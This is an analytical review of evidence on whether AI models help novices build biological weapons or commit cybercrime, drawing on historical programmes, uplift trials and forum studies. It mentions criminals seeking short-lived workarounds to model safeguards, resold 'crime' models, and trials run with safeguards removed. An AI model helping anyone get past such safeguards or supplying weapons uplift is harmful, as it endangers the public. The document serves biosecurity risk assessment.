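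Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such results by how well each programme let people create knowledge and pass it on. Secrecy kept Soviet scientists from learning who else in the programme might have solved their problem, and fear of punishment led some to fake results. The American programme suffered more from neglect than from fear. About a dozen agencies had a say in it, and it had nobody like General Leslie Groves, who kept politicians committed to the Manhattan Project. Iraq began with some competent scientists but replaced them with loyal ones. Leaving scientists alone was not enough either. In South Africa the director, Wouter Basson, had almost complete freedom from political and military control and used it for personal gain, and a dentist he trusted ran one of the programme's laboratories.

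In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), four scholars reviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book and she replied. One reviewer, Jacques Hymans, had blamed bad management for the slow pace of later nuclear programmes. He accepted most of her argument but complained that the book never clearly defined success. South Africa's programme, for example, did its main job of supplying assassination weapons to the apartheid government's death squads. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that a footnote defined an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties. By that standard, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded.

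The definition matters because biological agents can do a lot of harm without meeting it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hymans noted that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that this was an accident with an agent still in development, and that an agent is not a weapon. She also leaves out the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who gave some 750 people in Oregon food poisoning in 1984, because their method was crude and local. Both exclusions are consistent with her definition, but they limit her findings to military-grade weapons, and the barrier to lesser attacks may be much lower. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews had the same limit, since they were about advanced nuclear weapons.

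Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme produced anything if its organisation was as bad as the book described. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have given scientists places to hide from Moscow, whereas nobody in Iraq's small programme could escape Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected this, saying that every Soviet facility had political officers. She credited a few directors and politicians who found ways around the system. But if a few capable people can rescue a badly organised programme, the way a programme is organised is a poor guide to whether it will succeed.

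It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from secrecy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that any covert programme has to divide up its work and prefer loyal staff to able ones, so the treaty banning biological weapons hampers even the states that break it. But the governments and groups that have defied the ban include dictatorships and a cult, which might have run an open programme badly too. The next covert programme will have similar problems if secrecy caused them, but it could do better under a better manager if the cause was poor leadership.

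### A rich cult and its specialists

Aum Shinrikyo is the main case of a group without state backing. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reports new evidence from interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of whom were on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned the members in detail about biological weapons before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people.

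Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and grew to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, with some two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. It recruited people who felt their lives lacked purpose. Early recruits became the inner circle of its leader, Shoko Asahara, and about a dozen of them carried out the killings and attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. The crimes bound the inner circle together, because anyone who left was already implicated.

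This arrangement helped preserve secrecy, but the cult had to find its weapons scientists among people it already trusted. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Bleek counts this as some relevant expertise but notes that the head had no practical experience with the kind of organism the cult chose. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats the staff as novices. The work was also interrupted when police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990. The cult thought a raid would follow and dismantled its weapons facilities, then resumed biological work in 1992. None of its biological attacks is known to have hurt anyone.

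Aum's chemical programme had the same leader, money and secrecy as its biological programme, yet in 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Bad leadership therefore cannot fully explain why the biological programme failed. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributes the difference to the work itself, saying that biology demands "a hands-on feel" whereas properly trained chemists can follow a recipe. That may be right, but the cult's chemists may instead have been better suited to their task than its biologists were to theirs.

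Bleek found so many separate causes of failure in Aum's biological programme that removing any one of them would probably not have saved it. This counts against the view that advice from an AI model would have made the difference, and also against the view that a lack of tacit knowledge in particular explains the failure. Bleek thinks that bungling contributed as much as the inherent difficulty, and that a later group might bungle less. Aum kept trying after each failure, so a failed attack may be a warning that a more competent one will follow.

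Asahara came to suspect that American officials had exaggerated how easy biological weapons were to make, to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his organisation had become interested in these weapons because its enemies kept saying they were simple to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants governments to publicise the difficulty. One of her reviewers, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, wondered whether it would be better to let such groups waste their efforts. She answered that the obstacles that defeat one group may not defeat another, and that American intelligence has a poor record of judging which groups will fail.

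### Learning from manuals

Aum's members had laboratories and colleagues, but many later militants had only documents from the internet. *Beyond the Internet* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Kenney, draws on fieldwork in Britain and Spain to examine how much such documents helped. Kenney distinguishes *techne*, general technical knowledge that someone can write down, from *metis*, the practical cunning that people get from doing a thing repeatedly in a particular place. This is close to the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Online manuals supplied *techne* but little *metis*, and militants who had relied on them often made elementary mistakes. Kenney concluded that people learn terrorism, like other crafts, mainly through practice and contact with those who have done it.

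His cases are of conventional attacks, which need much less science than biological weapons, so the gap may be wider in biology. However, the cases come largely from police investigations and trials, which are more likely to involve careless plotters than careful ones. Also, readers of the manuals of the 2000s who got stuck had to find an expert or guess, whereas a reader with an AI model can describe what went wrong and ask again.

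### Brent and McKelvey's objection

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the need for tacit knowledge should not reassure anyone about the risk of biological weapons. RAND, an American research organisation, published their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Many safety assessments by AI developers and others underestimate the risk, they say, because the assessments assume that making a biological weapon requires know-how that no model can put into words, and use tests that don't resemble real projects closely enough.

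According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post that sets out the paper's reasoning, Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that matters to a technical project and that people cannot easily articulate. Under this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They then divide what others call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that each can be made explicit. If they are right, what is called tacit knowledge is mostly advice that people could write down but haven't, and a model could provide it.

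Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo in 2011 and then shot 69 others dead. Breivik had no scientific training and no teacher. He worked alone from material he found online and took the project from idea to working device. Instructions were not enough. By his own account, he had to choose between alternatives, make do with what he could get, and repeatedly work out why something had failed. He therefore supports their argument better than someone who had simply followed a recipe, because he did alone what people usually say a novice needs a mentor for. They also contend that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

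Brent and McKelvey held long conversations with three AI models from 2024, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about a demanding laboratory task with a virus. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already help a motivated person to develop a biological weapon. They recommend tests based on everything a project needs to succeed, but doubt that better tests alone will be enough.

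Other evidence supports the claim that models can supply more than textbook knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which a model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, using knowledge that virologists consider rare. Specialists previously passed on much of that knowledge in person. In Collins's terms, it was relational tacit knowledge, and models now have a good deal of it.

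Breivik's case refutes the claim that an untrained person can never succeed alone. It does not show how likely success is, because it was chosen for having succeeded and does not show how many others tried and gave up. He also worked with chemicals, and Danzig explains Aum's record by arguing that following a recipe works better in chemistry than in biology. Comparing how complicated the two kinds of work are does not settle this, since even a short procedure can depend on practised skill.

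In the conversations, the three models gave advice that people qualified to judge it considered good, but no untrained person then tried to follow it. Laboratory trials have since examined whether beginners can act on such advice. The models are now long out of date, but this does not weaken the argument, because newer ones would presumably give better advice.

### The reply: teams and places

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that defining tacit knowledge as unwritten tips covers only one kind of it. She agrees that colleagues pass on such tips by talking. But people also do things that matter without being aware of them, and newcomers pick these up by working beside them for months, often without either person noticing. Other knowledge is shared by a group, or consists of an organisation's habits and division of work. An AI model can describe good habits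 to a group, but it cannot supply the experience of having worked together for years.

She also objects that Brent and McKelvey's approach leaves out local adaptation. Instructions record what worked in one laboratory, with its own equipment, supplies and staff, and anyone who uses them elsewhere has to find out by experiment what needs to change. Novices are poorly equipped to do this, and may be unable to tell whether a failure came from the model's advice, their own technique or the different conditions. Experts can tell more easily, but they also have to test the advice in the laboratory.

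The Stepnogorsk case supports her on this point better than any argument about definitions. For its last three years, the factory had the weapon's designers on site, where they could answer any question and see and touch the work. A model that answers questions perfectly would offer less than that. Still, the factory eventually succeeded through persistent trial and error, as Breivik did. Both sides therefore accept that people without the right experience can succeed this way. They disagree about how long it takes, how much a model shortens it, and whether a small group can keep going that long without running out of money or being caught.

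Her point about teams applies most strongly to large programmes. A state that wants a military weapon has to coordinate many kinds of specialist, and giving each one better advice does not solve that problem. One or two people with a modest aim have less to coordinate, but they would also lack most of these specialists. A general model might be best at filling that gap, because it has some information on every field.

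### Do kits and services remove the need for skill?

Deskilling means changing a job, usually through new equipment, so that people with less skill can do it. Warnings that deskilling would let amateurs make biological weapons are much older than AI. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, officials and commentators have given such warnings about each major advance in biotechnology since the 1980s.

Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr gave a careful version of this view in *What Rough Beast?* (2009). They pointed out that deskilling is an explicit goal of synthetic biology, whose practitioners try to make engineering organisms more like assembling standard parts. If they succeed, more people will be able to do the work, including some with bad intentions. Mukunda and colleagues saw little immediate danger but were much less sure about the longer term.

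Vogel doubts that the skill disappears. For *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* she interviewed the scientists behind experiments that had alarmed security officials in the early 2000s. One experiment had looked quick and easy to repeat because it used published information and commercially available products. It turned out to depend on a routine preparatory task that students learn in class but that only some members of the New York laboratory did well. A researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning the task and eventually succeeded, but could not reproduce the result back in Belgium.

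James Revill and Catherine Jefferson published an article on the Biological Weapons Convention in 2014. According to Philip Egert's summary in the roundtable, they argued that governments that neglect the practical difficulties get a distorted view of what new biotechnology makes possible, and so design poor policies. The idea has had some official influence. In 2015 the American delegation cited both Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in a paper on tacit knowledge that it submitted to a meeting of the treaty's members.

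Commercial kits are an example of codification, because the manufacturer has worked out part of a procedure and built it into the product. They save time and are widely used in biology. But kits sometimes fail, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes scientists asking colleagues online how to fix one, trying the answer, and finding that it does not work in their own laboratory. One of her former students studied a common machine that supposedly automates a whole procedure and found that it automates a single step. The user needs less manual skill but more ability to diagnose faults in somebody else's design. AI models now do well on tests of this diagnostic skill, so AI may weaken the argument that kit users still need expertise, which held for earlier kits.

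Contract services package expertise in a way that leaves the customer even less to do, because a specialist firm carries out part of the work. A firm that checks its customers can also turn some away. Automated laboratories may come to work in the same way. Olvera reports that experts currently have to recalibrate them for each new kind of work, but even the most sceptical biosecurity specialists she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise transferable eventually.

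### Reading a record of failure

Pessimistic forecasts about biological weapons have a poor record so far. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, reports that an American commission predicted in 2008 that terrorists would attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. No such attack occurred. The reviewer had often given lectures based on the same assumptions as the commission's.

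However, the lack of attacks is weaker evidence for the barrier than it looks, because few groups seem to have tried. Egert points out that terrorists compare weapons by cost, speed and publicity. A group that can cause a catastrophe with ordinary explosives has little reason to spend years on a biological project that may fail. If lack of interest explains most of the lack of attacks, attacks could increase even if the work stays just as difficult.

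In the attempts that took place, money, materials and documents were not enough. These cases do not show the minimum skill needed, because each programme had several problems at once and most had ambitious goals. They are also mainly evidence about people who started without the relevant experience. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who would have had the experience that Aum's staff lacked. This suggests that the need for expertise stops some people but not everyone.

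All of these programmes also predate useful AI, and most predate modern biotechnology. Far more people now have laboratory training than when Aum was recruiting, and as with Kemp's centrifuges, this rise in ordinary skill could lower the barrier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds substantial uncertainty about how far AI changes the practical risk, partly because of material obstacles and partly because the relevant studies are hard to do. Some major developers have nevertheless added stronger safeguards to recent models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

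## Controlled experiments: does AI give beginners practical skill?

The most direct way to find out whether a model meaningfully helps novices is to put novices in a laboratory, give half of them the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Researchers call this an uplift trial, where uplift means how much more people achieve with AI than without it.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI. If participants chose their own group, the keener or better-trained ones might pick AI more often, and the comparison would partly measure those differences. The control group keeps ordinary internet access because a real beginner would have it, and the trial should measure only what AI adds.

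Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a harmless task that requires similar skills. They also decide beforehand what counts as success, because with enough measurements to choose from afterwards, they could almost always find one on which the AI group did better. Ideally, whoever judges the work does not know which group produced it.

Early laboratory trials were tiny. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) describes one from 2024 with eight participants and fairly basic procedures. AI made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this to suggest that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. The tasks may also have been too easy to show whether AI helped.

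### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used cannot replicate by itself, which makes it safer to study.

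The staff taught participants laboratory safety and gave them four hours' training in using AI, but did not teach them biology. Participants received goals without instructions and had to work out which equipment and materials they needed. Half had only the internet, with AI tools, email and messaging blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous content.

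The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
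| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. People with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or raising them to about two and a half times what they were, but make a much larger effect unlikely. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, the top of the interval corresponds to about 17% succeeding with it.

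The trial could not narrow this down because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Forecasters had also expected more beginners to succeed. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The result clearly contradicts the prediction that about a quarter of AI users would succeed, but the confidence interval includes the rough doubling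 of the success rate that forecasters expected from AI. The trial's firmest finding is that the work was harder for beginners than most forecasters thought, with or without AI.

The secondary results mostly favour the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences is statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, success rates on that task differed significantly, at 80% for the AI group and 63% for the control group. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. By pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74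 to 2.62.

These results are suggestive at best. The researchers added the pooled analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main one. The 22 steps are also not independent, since anyone who reaches the last step of a task has done the earlier ones. AI from mid-2025 probably helped beginners somewhat, especially in getting started, but it did not make them competent.

### Better results on paper

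Trials of written work are cheaper, and their results have changed as models have improved. RAND ran an early trial in 2023 and published the results in 2024. Participants planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. AI made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were. The models sometimes refused to help and are now so old that the result is mainly of historical interest. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in a similar way with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Both groups did slightly better with the model, but again the difference was not significant.

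In May 2025 Anthropic reported a much larger effect in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte scored the drafts on the key steps. The internet-only group averaged 25%, while the group using Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, a 2.53-fold improvement. The improvement with an earlier Claude model was 1.53-fold.

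The ratio of 2.53 compares the plans' scores, not their chances of working, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic had decided in advance that a fivefold improvement would create significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8-fold would be acceptable. But if the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score is only a fourfold improvement, so the fivefold threshold was out of reach. There was also a threshold for raw scores. Anthropic considered 2.53 close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it introduced them as a precaution.

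Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's 2023 exercise to better models. That probably explains most of the difference, but Anthropic's participants also used a model without the safeguards that had hindered RAND's participants. Few developers publish anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

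The largest effect comes from problems that people can solve entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. However, the written tests relied on just ten of the novices, each of whom alternated between working with AI and without it.

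Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI help scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people were not getting the most out of the models, and found that participants who deferred more to the model tended to score higher.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to cover practical knowledge that textbooks mostly leave out. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong, often with a photograph, and lists possible explanations. An answer counts only if it includes every correct explanation and no wrong ones. Virologists average about 22% on questions in their own specialities. In the trial, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it.

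### Why the bench and the paper disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the work. A written plan earns credit for each good part, but an experiment with one serious mistake usually produces nothing. If Anthropic had failed every plan with a critical error, both of its groups would have scored zero. AI looked more useful in the bench trial on the individual steps, where partial progress also earned credit.

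The written questions also leave out some of the work. A beginner has to notice that the experiment went wrong, photograph the relevant thing and describe the procedure in the right terms before a model can help. Someone has already done this by the time a virologist writes a test question. In the bench trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image.

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners also cannot tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, and do not know what to ask next. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the control group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A demonstration may convey more than text for work that depends on handling things and judging how they look.

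The trial's results do not fit neatly with the idea that beginners fail because they lack tacit knowledge. Growing cells was meant to be a task that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half the control group managed it with the internet and practice. Assembling DNA was much harder, but there the models often got wrong what can be written down, giving incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the right ones about equally often. A better model could fix these errors without anyone becoming more skilful at the bench, so the mid-2025 failures are weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a late-2026 model.

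In a long virology exercise in the computer-based trial, every participant received the key scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the paper already contained the information that AI would otherwise have helped participants find. This comparison is less reliable than the others, because participants were accidentally given incomplete instructions and some models refused to answer.

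### Is the tacit knowledge barrier ending?

Richard Moulange works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that results on the Virology Capabilities Test refute the claim that AI can never overcome the tacit knowledge barrier. The test covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which he and his colleagues had identified as important constraints on past weapons attempts. OpenAI's best model in early 2025 scored about 45%, twice what experts scored in their own fields. Teams of experts scored about 40%.

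Moulange concedes that the test cannot measure physical skills such as holding a pipette, but he thinks many sceptics have never heard of the result. He also expects practical benefits to lag behind what models can do, because people take time to adopt new tools. He knows of doctoral students who already ask a chatbot about their failed experiments instead of waiting for a monthly meeting with their professor. He adds that a model could now help terrorist groups avoid some of the mistakes they made in the past.

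Sceptics reply that the test measures the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published in June 2025, found that existing evaluations were not strong evidence that models let amateurs develop biological weapons, because the evaluations missed important physical bottlenecks. It did not claim that these bottlenecks were decisive, and it described Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards as largely justified. It suggested that a trial in which people did physical work would answer the sceptics.

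The bench trial was such a test, and mid-2025 models did not pass it. Moulange is right about relational tacit knowledge, since models now have more of these unwritten tips than most virologists. But a beginner with access to all those tips can still fail, for the reasons the bench trial showed. Neither kind of trial tests the knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes to teams.

The trial's result changed the forecasters' estimates only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though most of them either left their estimate unchanged or raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates in case a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median was then 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI, so a fivefold increase in the success rate would only about double the forecasters'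 estimate of the risk.

### Newer models, experts and hackers

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the bench trial with 2026 models, though Active Site says it is committed to repeating the method. The forecasters expect slow progress, predicting that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They overestimated AI the first time and may now be overcorrecting, since models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

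Newer trials test written work, and some involve trained biologists. Anthropic reported one in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virus, and graders looked for 18 errors that would each ruin the work. The twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete procedure. Mythos Preview working alone made 4.0 errors, so the biologists added little. Anthropic warns that a significant gap would remain between writing even a perfect procedure and carrying it out.

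In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI can replace a specialist, according to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, worked out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

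This study had only five teams and no group working without AI, so it is closer to an anecdote than a trial. Still, it suggests that AI now makes it much easier for a trained scientist to move into a neighbouring field, at least on paper. Anthropic's other tests for the same card found that the model still gave overoptimistic plans and guessed at some figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. This qualifies the finding that beginners do better when they defer to a model. Deferring raises their scores on a test where the model is usually right, but in a long project a single unnoticed error can waste months.

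People who already have some expertise may therefore be the most likely to benefit. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Yet no one seems to have published a controlled trial of experienced biologists using AI at the bench. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the bench trial, explains that such trials are harder because experts are more difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research with dangerous applications needs closer oversight.

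Cybersecurity has even less evidence of this kind. In 2024 Meta reported a study of 62 employees, half of them novices at hacking, who attempted one challenge with internet access and then a similar one with both internet access and the Llama 3 model. They did not do significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, so the study could not separate the model's help from practice, and the model is now long out of date. There seems to be no randomised trial of beginners in hacking on the scale of Active Site's. This gap matters because hacking happens on a computer, where a model can do the work itself and the user's manual skill matters much less.

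### Motivation, practice and teamwork

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They were conscientious but had no ideological motive, and the rules forbade them to study the subject at home, whereas someone like Breivik would have studied every evening. They had at most 156 hours over eight weeks, far less than the years that professionals at Stepnogorsk needed. A person who fails in eight weeks might succeed in a year, and if AI mainly helps people get further before getting stuck, its benefit might grow with time.

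Participants also worked alone, so they could not divide the tasks by skill. A small group that did so might complete all three core tasks even if no member could do so alone. METR adds that beginners may need time to learn to use AI well, and that outside developers may need months to build scaffolding that makes a new model more useful. For all these reasons, the trial may underestimate what a determined group could do.

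Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality. The organisers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants didn't have to hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one working process. Combining tasks is a large part of integration expertise, so the trial provides little evidence on whether AI can supply that expertise.

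Speed is a more basic problem. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of people able to run such trials, and proposes one every six months to check the faster written tests. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's September assessment, raises the concern that slow evaluations graded by experts will become outdated as models improve, and calls for new automated ones. Automated tests can keep up with new models, but strong scores on written tests were part of the reason experts expected much more from the beginners in Cambridge than they achieved.

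## Observation of criminals: forums and AI company records

A trial can measure how much AI helps volunteers with a set task, but not whether criminals use it or what they gain from it. Researchers can get more direct evidence from cybercrime forums, and AI companies can get it from the accounts they ban. Forum researchers mostly find that AI has changed little, while Anthropic describes people with few skills carrying out attacks that used to need a team.

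### What forum members say about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for threads that mention AI. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between the start of November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

The researchers read 3,202 of these discussions closely. They chose about 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and used a small open-weight model to select the rest as likely to concern AI-assisted coding. The model's selection alone would have been misleading because it was full of long arguments about coding and had much less spam and petty fraud than the random samples. One researcher also read over 20,000 other discussions to get to know the forums better.

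Forum members were very interested in AI, but few reported gaining much from it. Beginners gained the least, because they could already buy or download ready-made scripts that worked, whereas code from a model often had mistakes that they could not find or describe well enough for the model to fix. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial had similar trouble recognising wrong answers. People who could already program saved time on routine work, much of it for their day jobs or hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software vulnerability or to make malicious software substantially better.

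Some sellers offered models supposedly built for crime, and WormGPT was the best known. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about what these products might do, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who said they had developed one of them later admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT.

Safeguards on mainstream models also hindered members, who complained from late 2024 that workarounds were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. A downloaded open-weight model avoids this problem because its developer cannot change it, but members found such models slower, less capable and demanding to run. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards discourage beginners and make it hard to build a business on misusing a model, but do not stop a determined attacker. This conclusion applies to 2025 and will hold less well if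 open-weight models become good enough for the same work.

Chatbots also did not replace the forums as a place to learn. Newcomers wanted company and status among other hackers as well as information, and many disliked machine-written replies. Kenney found something similar among militants, who learned mainly through practice and contact with experienced people.

### Why coding is rarely the bottleneck

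A beginner can commit many cybercrimes without programming because much of the deskilling happened before AI. Early hackers built their own tools. Later hackers sold tools that were hard to use, then found that customers would also pay for help setting them up. Eventually it became more profitable to run the tool for the customer and charge for the result. This arrangement, called crime as a service, is the plainest form of packaging. One group breaks into companies and sells the access, and another rents out networks of hijacked computers, so the buyer doesn't need to know how to do either.

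Running a cybercrime business remains difficult. Hughes and colleagues argue that most cybercrime depends less on coding than on administration, dealing with customers and "cashing out" (turning the proceeds into money the criminal can safely spend). The police, security companies and internet providers try to make these tasks harder. Better code does little to help with them, so a gang could use AI for all its programming and still face the same limits.

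AI agents could in principle take over some of the logistics. To judge how far this had gone, Hughes and colleagues set out two scenarios. In the more extreme one, the Stand-Alone Complex (named after a Japanese science-fiction series), agents run most of the operation, and one person can buy a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" instead of relying on today's chain of suppliers and staff. In the milder one, Vibercrime (from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it), AI helps with code and simple administration. Experienced criminals work somewhat faster and more beginners join in, but the business stays much the same. AI would supply most of the integration expertise in the first scenario and only a small part of it in the second.

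They found that by the end of 2025 even Vibercrime overstated the change. They saw almost no discussion of using agents for logistics and no market for such a service. The clearest gains were in schemes that already depended on volume, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running social media bots and keeping up conversations in romance scams. Members often made only a few hundred dollars a week from these schemes and still did a lot of editing and supervision by hand.

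These gains also tended to shrink as AI use spread. As more people filled the web with cheap text, each page earned less, and Google's AI summaries drew visitors away. Some romance scammers complained that potential victims were turning to chatbots for companionship.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that the researchers' message to industry was "don't panic yet". They were more worried about companies adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. AI can therefore lower the barrier to cybercrime by creating easier targets, even if criminals learn nothing from it.

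### Specialists for hire

Criminals who cannot make AI work for them may be able to pay someone who can. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study in which the criminologist Benoît Dupont and colleagues examined 163 threads from 21 forums, with 1,661 contributors, from January to July 2025. Fifty of the threads concerned AI products marketed for crime. Many of these products were mainstream models resold behind a different interface. Buyers complained about quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed.

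On some of the more exclusive forums, criminals also sold integration expertise directly, charging by the hour to set up a model and connect it to a client's existing tools. This expertise was scarce enough that sellers could charge for it, but buyers could find it without knowing anyone in the trade.

The market seems to have grown since then. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, reports more offers since 1 January 2026 to hire or partner with specialists who can put AI to work for others. Recruiters who had looked for programmers and con artists began advertising for "prompt engineers". Sophos does not say how many advertisements it saw and did not verify what sellers claimed about their products. But criminals would have little reason to recruit such people if a model could do the whole job for a beginner. The advertisements suggest that the skill still matters and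 that a gang can recruit people who have it instead of learning it.

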